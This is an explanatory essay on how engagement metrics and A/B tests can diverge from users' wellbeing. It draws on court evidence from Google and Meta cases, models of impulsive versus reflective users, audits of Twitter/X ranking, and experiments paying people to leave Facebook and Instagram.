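The figures also give a rough dollar estimate of the harm of being left out. On average, a TikTok user is $55 better off when everyone uses the app than when she alone has quit, and another $24 better off when nobody uses it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse, over four weeks, than being on a campus without it. For Instagram the gap is $53. An economist who asks only how much users would need to be paid to quit while others stay finds a surplus of $55 and concludes that TikTok benefits them. An A/B test has the same limitation,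 because it changes the app for some users while nearly everyone they know stays on it.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact sums. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students do not represent users in general. Removing Instagram from a campus also differs from removing it everywhere, since friends at home would still be posting. Four weeks is short, and a student might pay for a shared month off from an app she would want back afterwards. The Instagram average depends on a minority with strong feelings, because only 46% of its users put a negative value on having it on campus.

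The monetary answers also fit poorly with what students said when asked directly whether they would prefer a world without each platform. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative monetary value on its presence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% gave a negative value and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The two kinds of answer are reportedly highly correlated from person to person, which lends the monetary answers some support, but the gap for TikTok is large enough to leave the size of its trap uncertain.

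Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take time away from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. But only 5% of students wanted a world without a maps app, which the study included for comparison, so the answers were not simply complaints about phones. The study makes a strong case that a person can value access to a platform and still wish that nobody had it. It is not known how many people outside American colleges feel this way.

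### What short tests miss

Users may take months to lose trust in a product. Facebook once gave a random group of users a version of its ranking algorithm with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

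Facebook's notification test followed the same pattern as YouTube's. For more than a year, Facebook sent one group only the notifications it judged relevant. Time spent fell at first, so a test of ordinary length would have counted against the change. After a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, the group was spending more time on Facebook than the control group. Meta's analysts published the result in 2022 under a title that also claimed a rise in user satisfaction. The result is encouraging, but companies tend to publish tests that turned out well for everyone. If time spent had stayed 1% lower permanently, users might still have preferred getting fewer notifications, but the test would have counted as a failure by the usual criterion.

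Instagram has since cut notifications too. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates how much activity a notification adds, whereas an earlier model used click rates. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Meta (2025) reports a further cut, along with a higher click rate. A higher click rate is weak evidence of improvement, since it usually rises when a company stops sending notifications that people ignore.

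The workshop experts did not think short tests usually point in the wrong direction. Netflix compared the results of 200 of its tests at two weeks and at two months, and would have made the same launch decision in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers could not find any test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts said reversals are most common when a change affects the quality of content, when a game pressures its players to spend money, and in some price tests. They added that little systematic evidence is public, partly because companies run few long tests and stop the obviously bad ones early.

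Two months might also have been too short to catch Facebook's change of direction, which came somewhere between one month and two years. More importantly, these comparisons are between early use and later use. If a change draws people into an unhappy habit, use will be up at both two weeks and two months, so comparing the two results won't reveal the harm.

Tests also miss people outside the groups they compare. Short tests over-represent very active users, and anyone who gave up on the product before the test began may not appear at all. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years and found that they spend much less time there. But Cunningham and colleagues note that these tests measured only the people reading the feed, so they did not estimate effects on the people who write the posts or on the readers' friends.

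Suppose a user in the treatment group posts more because a new ranking formula rewards him for mocking his colleagues. The colleagues he upsets are spread across the treatment and control groups, so their distress lowers both averages by about the same amount and doesn't show up when the groups are compared.

### Usage targets in court

Lawsuits have made public some of what companies said internally about these measures. In the American antitrust case over Google's search business, the Justice Department argued that Google benefits when people take longer to search, because it can show adverts with every query, Gizmodo reports. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, had written in a draft email that Google could raise queries "quite easily in the short term in user negative ways", for example by turning off spell correction. He testified that Google would never do these things and that he had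 not sent the draft. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) adds that Gomes and Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive he had written the draft for, agreed to stop using queries as a metric. Search Engine Land reports that Google then adopted a measure based on groups of queries, which sounds close to the count of tasks that Bing's researchers had wanted.

The pressure to raise queries continued. In a spring 2019 email, which the Justice Department (2023) released as a trial exhibit, an executive named Jerry wrote that his side was "neutral to mechanism" as long as Google could reverse a loss of desktop queries. He also hoped to increase queries over the longer term while improving the user experience. Search Engine Journal describes a reply in which another executive, Anil Sabharwal, wanted to roll out two changes at once. Later in the exchange he asked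 how much damage to the user experience and long-term retention his colleagues would accept. His question was an internal warning, but it does not prove that any change Google launched did harm. In its response to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue*, Google said it was constantly launching improvements for advertisers and users.

An example comes from another antitrust case, which the Federal Trade Commission brought against Meta and the court dismissed. In a Facebook test described in a 2021 presentation, people shared more original posts but spent less time on the app. *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile* reports that the commission's lawyer called this bad for Facebook, because people who have seen all their friends' posts and don't come back see fewer adverts. Facebook's witness replied that users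 had also opened the app less often and that its score for meaningful social interaction had fallen. All of these are engagement metrics, so they don't show whether users preferred the new version.

Lawsuits over social media and young people deal with harm more directly. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* describes a 2026 Los Angeles trial in which a 20-year-old woman known as KGM claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which they said the companies had designed to "hook" young users. Meta answered that her difficulties had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television, and that she had watched its short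 videos for an average of one minute a day.

The jury found both companies negligent in March and awarded $6 million, 70% of it against Meta. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that half was punitive, because jurors found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Jurors had to decide only whether negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, not the sole cause. Meta has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

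Jurors saw evidence of internal warnings and of success by the usual metrics. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* recounts a 2019 presentation at Meta which stated that "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2021 that research suggested the effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". Another document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. Measured by return visits, this is an excellent result, even though Instagram requires its users to be at least 13. The documents help to show what Meta knew, but the verdict concerned negligent design, and the jury did not have to decide whether Meta had kept any particular change because a test showed higher use.

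A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a similar case, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a group of states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal ended a federal trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify as expected, so the jury reached no finding on the states' claims.

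## When people stay longer than they want to

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits accused the companies of putting use ahead of their users' interests. But in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to argue that a company that wanted only to make its users happy could do similar harm. They compare such a company to the host of a party who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host's only mistake is to assume that people eat what they want to eat. A company that relies on revealed preference likewise assumes that people spend as much time on its platform as they want to.

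### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share control of her decisions. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, she continues to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep her there.

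Four quantities describe her situation:

- p is the chance that an item pulls her on to the next one, whether or not she wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more.
- v is the mean value of an item to her reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

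As long as she wants more, p makes no difference, because she would stay anyway. The chance that she has had enough is 1 − q after each item, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. After that the items give her nothing, and each one costs her W. She sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. For a user who visits, therefore,

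expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value would be negative, she stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose W = 1 and v = 1.5. Only p changes across the first four rows of this table, and q changes as well in the last row.

| p | q | Items per session | Value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
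| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 items. In one, the user stays because the content keeps interesting her, and the session is worth 7. In the other, she has usually had enough after ten items but sees four more because she can't easily stop, and the session is worth 1. A platform that records only session length cannot tell the two feeds apart, however many users it has. Surveys or the number of people who visit at all might distinguish them.

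### Why the longest session is worth nothing

If the platform starts with p = 0.5 and tests a change that raises it to 0.8, sessions become 27% longer, from 11 items to 14. The change wins the A/B test even though the value of a session falls by three-quarters.

If the platform can change only p, every increase makes sessions longer and less valuable to the user, as long as she keeps visiting. A team that keeps every change that lengthens sessions will stop only when a visit is worth nothing to her, which in this example happens at p = 5/6. The app could have given her a benefit of 5. If the team goes any further, she quits, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who go "cold turkey", and remark, without giving data, that those who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest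 users.

A company with many users would probably lose them more gradually, because people differ in what else they could be doing. With q and v as before, someone whose time elsewhere is worth 1.2 per item will stop visiting once she averages more than 2.5 unwanted items per visit, while someone whose time elsewhere is worth 0.8 will tolerate up to 8.75. As p rises, people with good alternatives leave first, and the average session among those who remain can keep getting longer.

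### When length and value rise together

Content that appeals to the impulsive self is often better in other ways too. A funny video about history may be both harder to leave and more worthwhile than a dull one. To represent this, Kleinberg and colleagues let the value of an item rise with p:

v = v₀ + αp

where v₀ is the value of an item with no pull and α sets how fast value rises with pull. Take v₀ = 1.5 and α = 0.4, with W and q still at 1 and 0.9. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 now lengthens the session from 10 items to 11 and increases its value from 5 to 6. A team that pursued longer sessions would have done its users good up to this point. At p = 0.8, however, the session lasts 14 items and is worth only 4.2. The longest session that the user will accept has about 18.6 items, with p close to 0.9, and is again worth nothing.

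Some pull helps here because the user gets extra value from each of the ten or so items she wants, while a small p takes up very little of her time afterwards. In general, pull helps only if α exceeds W(1 − q), which is 0.1 in this example. If value rises more slowly than that, any increase in p makes her worse off.

A longer session can also be worth less to the user without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose that p = 0 and that a platform replaces items with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 by items with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95. The session doubles from 10 items to 20, but its value falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Bing's users were in a similar position when they searched more because the results were bad. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises session length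 is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, it either has more pull than the best content or holds interest for longer but gives less value per item.

Their model also supports using engagement metrics in some cases. If none of the available content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing whatever produces the longest sessions gives users nearly the best possible result. The paper compares such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

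When a site shows a choice of videos, each thumbnail is another chance to tempt the user's impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, five together have a 67% chance. More choice also lets the reflective self pick something better, so the best number is rarely one. But a site that maximises use will tend to show more thumbnails than is good for the user.

A break reminder has the opposite effect. In the model, it is an item that has no pull or value and leaves the wish for more unchanged. In the feed with p = 0.8, if reminders replace a tenth of the items and each takes as long as an item, the value of a session rises from 1 to about 1.3. In the feed with p = 0, the same reminders lower the value from 5 to about 3.9.

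### Whether the reflective self is right

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two conflicting sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the actual ones. Their formula for value therefore counts every item after the user has had enough as a pure loss of W, even if she laughs at it.

A hedonist would object to that. The man who watched mildly amusing clips until midnight may still have got amusement worth 0.5 from each unwanted item. If so, the session at p = 5/6 would be worth 2.5, not 0, and he might give up an app that a hedonist would say was doing him some good. The reflective self can be wrong in other ways too. Someone may feel guilty about an evening of light entertainment only because the people around him look down on it.

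Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck argue in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) that any recommender has to choose whether to serve a user's reflective self or the self that gives in to temptation. They suggest that a platform could let users choose at the outset between their system and an engagement-based one, and they expect everyone to choose theirs because the reflective self would be making the choice. But then the result depends on when users are asked, and a user might choose differently at eleven at night with a clip half finished. Regret the next morning is some reason to prefer the earlier choice, though a weaker one if the user would regret any evening spent resting.

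### Whether people see it coming

In the model, the reflective self foresees how the impulsive self will behave. The user doesn't need to know p or q, but she must be able to judge the average value of a visit. This is plausible for someone who has used an app for years, but much less so for a new user or one whose feed has recently changed.

The assumption matters because it keeps the value of a visit from falling below zero. Suppose p rises to 0.9 but the user still believes it is 0.5. She expects to see 11 items and be better off by 4, but she sees 19 and is worse off by 4. She also keeps coming back, so there is no drop in use to warn the platform. For people who misjudge themselves in this way, the model understates the possible harm. Experiments have found self-control problems with social media, but they do not establish the value of p on any particular platform.

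A more recent simulation does not assume that users have good foresight. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), simulated users act on a mixture of habit and planning, both learned from experience, and a recommender adapts to what they accept. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into over-use, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. This differs from the two-selves model, in which strong pull eventually drives people away.

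Livella and colleagues then added a second module that is rewarded when a user declines content and penalised when a session runs long. Over-use fell, but many users stopped visiting altogether. Letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more moderate use. The result depends on the simulation, in which the researchers fixed the chance that a short visit would turn into a long one. Their label "addicted" describes a pattern of choices, not a diagnosis.

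In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta object to another part of the original model. Its user either keeps coming or quits, which they call "unsatisfactory" because people visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. In their version, every session makes another visit more likely for a while. The effect of impulsive appeal is shorter-lived than that of real value, so the timing of visits can reveal how much of each a user got. They prove that this works under certain conditions and test it on synthetic data, but they leave out long-term addiction. If an impulsive pull can last for years, their method could mistake it for value.

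### Whether the feed responds

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the platform draws items at random from a fixed mix. In their model, nothing the user does in a session affects what she sees next, and she doesn't change between sessions. They list habit formation as a topic for later work. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models the opposite possibility, a user whose interest declines with extended use.

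Real feeds learn from each response, which gives users some power over them. Shirali (2025) works out how much in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. For example, someone might open a music app at work wanting calm music, but also love a singer whose songs distract her. Those songs keep her listening for longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement would play them instead of calm music. She can steer it away from them by refusing them, but she gives up some enjoyment now.

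If enough other listeners really do want the singer, refusing pays only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that she must care about more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

future suggestions, where r is what each kind of track is worth to her. If a calm track is worth 10 and a song by the singer 5, looking two suggestions ahead is enough. If the song is worth 8, she has to look five ahead. Content that is nearly as good as what she came for is therefore the hardest to get rid of. A listener who doesn't look that far ahead plays the songs, and the algorithm goes on offering them.

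A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because she can signal what she wants without refusing every song. If the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm tracks do and pressing the button counts as a loss of 1, she needs to look only 3.5 suggestions ahead instead of five. The proof assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves and that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, which many people probably don't. Shirali offers no test with real listeners.

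### Choosing what to recommend to a tempted user

The two-selves model is about how long people stay, while Anwar and colleagues ask which item people pick. That choice matters more on a service such as Netflix, where a person chooses a film and then watches it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

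In their model, every option has an enrichment, which is what the person really gains from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two. They also have an option outside the platform, which may be better or worse than anything on it. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75, close to the typical weights in the researchers' simulations.

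| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score that decides the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 10 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |

If the user's alternative is gambling, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because she gambles anyway. If the platform recommends the science show, she watches it and gains 6. Adding cat videos to the list reduces that to 2, since she picks those instead. An extra option can do any amount of damage here if it is tempting and worthless enough, whereas in a standard model it can't hurt, because people are free to ignore it. If the alternative is revising for an exam, recommending the science show halves what the student gains, because she watches it instead of revising. The platform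 does better to recommend nothing, or the documentary, which she will ignore.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full information about these values should recommend, in each round, the one item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user goes elsewhere. Uğurel and Yabe reach a similar conclusion for outings. Their recommender withholds a suggestion when the estimated probability that a trip will be worth its cost is too low, or when the trip is expected to fall too far short of the best one the person could have found alone.

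In simulations by Anwar and colleagues with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were worse than what was on it, because it kept people away from those alternatives. This supports using engagement as a target, but a platform can rely on this argument only if it knows what its users would otherwise be doing, and most platforms have a strong incentive to assume it would be something worse.

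The researchers also used 32 million film ratings from the MovieLens website. The site doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers had to simulate those choices. They assumed that temptation never affects a rating, and their simulated users chose films according to the model. The test therefore shows that the method works if the model is right, but not whether real viewers choose that way.

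## What studies find about use, stated value and wellbeing

The models of tempted users include quantities that usage logs don't record, such as how much someone values an item on reflection and what else they would have done with their time. Researchers have tried to learn about these quantities by asking users to rate posts an algorithm picked, and by paying people to leave a platform for several weeks. Many more studies compare the moods of heavy and light users without changing either group's behaviour.

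Most of these studies report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who starts in the middle would score higher than 52% of people after a gain of 0.06 SD, and higher than 69% after a gain of 0.5 SD.

### Twitter's feed in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users through a paid survey website. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid and copied the first ten tweets in their feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, as Twitter's chronological feed would have shown them. Participants then rated all these tweets, usually about twenty, in random order. They judged what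 the tweet's author was feeling, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about hostility between the two sides.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in SD.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
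| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or the author's | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the text of the tweets, and its labels led to similar conclusions.

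Readers of Twitter's ranked feed reported slightly more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. This surprised the researchers because Twitter had chosen its ranking with the help of A/B tests, and they had assumed that a feed that brings people back would leave readers happier and less angry.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, but users' own ratings give it only a very slight advantage overall. Users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was probably better at choosing tweets about other subjects.

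Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the twenty or so. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but the drop in hostility came mainly from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and tweets from the other side became rarer. A user may sincerely want to see her opponents insulted, so a feed that follows her stated preferences can please her without making her fairer to the other side.

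Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility in the feed fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. At least in this small pool, the feed could become much less hostile without showing people anything they had rated lower.

The pool of tweets is also the simulation's main weakness. Engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce, and a real platform can choose from far more. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. They stopped to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past some. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. The audit captured people's reactions to single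 tweets, and those reactions may fade within the hour.

### How X ranks posts now

Twitter became X in July 2023 and has since replaced its ranking model, so these effect sizes come from a system that no longer runs. PPC Land reports that the code X released in January 2026 uses a model adapted from Grok-1, a large language model from xAI. The new system still ranks posts by predicted engagement. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X still adds up weighted predictions, as in the simplified formula given earlier.

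The weights have changed, however. In 2023 one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster reacted to it. In August 2026 X published new values that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. That release also made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a news report on Slashdot.

Outsiders have found earlier releases of X's code hard to check. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the timeline and found 13 places where it depends on something X had not released, such as a model or a list of labels. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The audit does not cover the August release, so X may have closed some of these gaps since.

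The weight on replies matters because people often reply to posts they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied X's feed in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with posts from accounts the user followed, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with the user's values. Fast Company Middle East reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which the researchers attribute to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. If replies are the cause, the lower weight should reduce the mismatch, though the result also depends on the other weights.

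A post that clashes with someone's values may still be worth her time. A woman who cares about tradition might want to know what its critics are arguing, but the study's measure would count their posts against the feed. Milli and colleagues asked more directly whether people wanted each tweet. Still, the two studies, using different methods in different years, both found a gap between what users respond to and what they say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also reports a gap, based on experiments with 141 and 250 people in which feeds ranked by users' stated values looked very different from the engagement-driven ones.

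### Paying people to leave

Someone can dislike half the posts in a feed and still be better off with it, since it may also be where she hears from her cousins. Researchers have paid some people to give up a platform to find out whether they are better off without it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Before the 2020 American election, they enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

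Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". The researchers tested 61 main outcomes, many of them political, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Facebook result remained significant, but the Instagram result missed the threshold they had set in advance.

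These effects are small. Leaving Facebook had about a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which was 0.27 SD in a review of 419 trials. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for a week or more. The average effect was 0.11 SD, but estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and both extremes came from studies with about 150 people.

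One of the seven was *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow. They paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found that this improved subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations, slightly more than the later estimate.

The 2020 experiment has limits despite its large sample. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it, and all of them had been willing to leave for $25 a week, so people who would badly miss the platform are probably under-represented. Those who left could also earn $125 more than the comparison group, which may have cheered some of them. The election may also have affected the results. The comparison group's mood fell by 0.07 to 0.09 SD by the time of the vote, although politically active people did not gain significantly more from leaving than others did.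 Several of the researchers work at Meta, but the project's terms gave the outside academics the final say over the analysis and did not allow Meta to block publication.

Participants also left while nearly everyone they knew stayed, so the experiment cannot show what they would gain if their friends left too. Researchers tried to estimate this in the study of collective traps on American campuses.

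### Where the freed time went

What people lose by spending an hour on a platform depends on what they would otherwise do with it. More than a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, and their total phone use did not change significantly. The time went in small amounts to TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsers and other apps.

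People in the 2018 experiment gave a different account. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and they said they spent more time offline, some of it watching television alone and some with family and friends. These were self-reports, and people are not good at remembering how they spent their time. By autumn 2020, TikTok was also much bigger and a pandemic was keeping many people from seeing their friends, so Facebook may really have displaced more time with other people in 2018 than in 2020.

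The tracking data make it less plausible, at least for Instagram, that the harm comes from spending less time with friends in person, which is a common explanation. If people who leave do not spend more time offline, seeing more of their friends cannot be why their mood improved. Allcott and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from differences between the apps themselves. Half an hour of Instagram seems to have been slightly worse for people's mood than half an hour of whatever replaced it.

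Engagement metrics would not have shown that people felt slightly better. As people moved from Instagram to other apps, one company's minutes of use fell and its rivals' rose by about the same amount.

### Using less without leaving

Many people would rather cut down on social media than deactivate their accounts. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered about 2,000 American smartphone users money for reducing their social media use for three weeks, a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, or both. Participants were not paid for setting limits.

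People who had been paid to use social media less continued to do so after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. People with a tool for limiting their use set limits that cut it by about 16%. Someone already spending the amount of time she wanted would have had no reason to do that. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as using their phones longer than intended.

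From these results the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, in which people partly fail to foresee their own behaviour. But the choice to set limits is direct evidence, from what users did as well as what they said, that they would rather not spend some of the time recorded in the log.

### Who gains from leaving

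An average gain of 0.041 SD can come from very different effects on individuals. Everyone might gain a little or, hypothetically, one person in ten might gain 0.5 SD while the rest each lose 0.01 SD. The second case would matter much more to a parent or a regulator.

Allcott and colleagues looked for such differences. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062). The result for young women fits with earlier concerns about Instagram and body image, so it is worth testing in a study designed for that purpose.

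People who had used a platform more heavily before the experiment did not gain significantly more from leaving it. If harm increased with time spent, heavier users should have benefited most, since they gave up the most time. The groups may have been too small to reveal a difference, but the result is still a reason not to use time spent to identify the people a platform harms. It is also a poor way to identify the people a platform helps.

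### The dispute over correlations

All of these experiments were on adults, but most of the public argument is about teenagers. The evidence on teenagers comes mainly from surveys that ask them how much they use screens and how they feel, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of 355,358 adolescents. They repeated their analysis under every reasonable combination of choices, such as which questions measure wellbeing and which background factors to adjust for. The link between technology use and wellbeing was negative but tiny, accounting for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing.

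Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that the analysis lumped social media together with television and other screen use, when the link is stronger for social media and for girls. They also argued that reporting the link as a percentage of variation makes a serious risk look trivial. To see how it can, suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, and 14% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of the others. Heavy use then accounts for slightly less than 0.4% of the variation in depression, yet depression is 40% more common among heavy users. Among a million teenagers, that would be 20,000 extra cases if heavy use were the cause.

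It is harder to settle whether social media use causes poor mental health, because a lonely girl may turn to her phone because she is lonely. The psychologist Candice Odgers made this argument in a 2024 article in *Nature* criticising Haidt's claim that social media is a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenage girls. In her reading, hundreds of studies have found no association, or small and mixed ones, and when researchers follow young people over time, those who go on to use social media more or differently are often already in distress.

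Orben's later work suggests that an average over all teenagers could hide the ages at which social media use matters most. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), which she wrote with Przybylski and two others, used data on about 84,000 people in Britain. It found a correlation between heavier use and lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again around the age of 19.

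Allcott and colleagues had survey answers and experimental results for the same people, so they could check how far correlations can be trusted. They estimated each platform's effect in the two usual ways, by comparing heavier with lighter users and by following the same people as their use changed. Both methods gave errors in unpredictable directions, and sometimes the wrong sign. Neither a weak correlation nor a strong one therefore shows whether social media is harmful. One review alone covers 226 correlational studies, and more of them would not fix the problem.

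Between 2008 and 2022, a standard measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 SD among Americans aged 18 to 24. Deactivating Instagram had an estimated effect about 17% as large in that age group. Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of that change, since five weeks away from an app is very different from a whole generation adopting it over fifteen years.

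Facebook opened to different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students who had access with students who did not yet, and finds that access worsened mental health by 0.085 SD. Because whole campuses got Facebook together, the estimate includes effects that students had on each other, which deactivation experiments leave out. Facebook had no news feed in those years, so the harm did not come from an algorithm that ranked posts for engagement.

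### Changing the feed and keeping the platform

An experiment in which people leave a platform compares it with whatever they do instead. To measure what is lost by maximising engagement, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change the ranking. The two kinds of experiment can suggest different remedies. Suppose an evening is worth 4 to someone on other apps, 3 on a platform ranked for engagement, and 6 on the same platform with a better ranking. An experiment on leaving would show that she gains 1 by quitting, but not that she would gain 3 from the better ranking. If the evening on the engagement-ranked platform were worth 5 instead, the experiment would show that the platform benefits her, although she would still be 1 worse off than with the better ranking.

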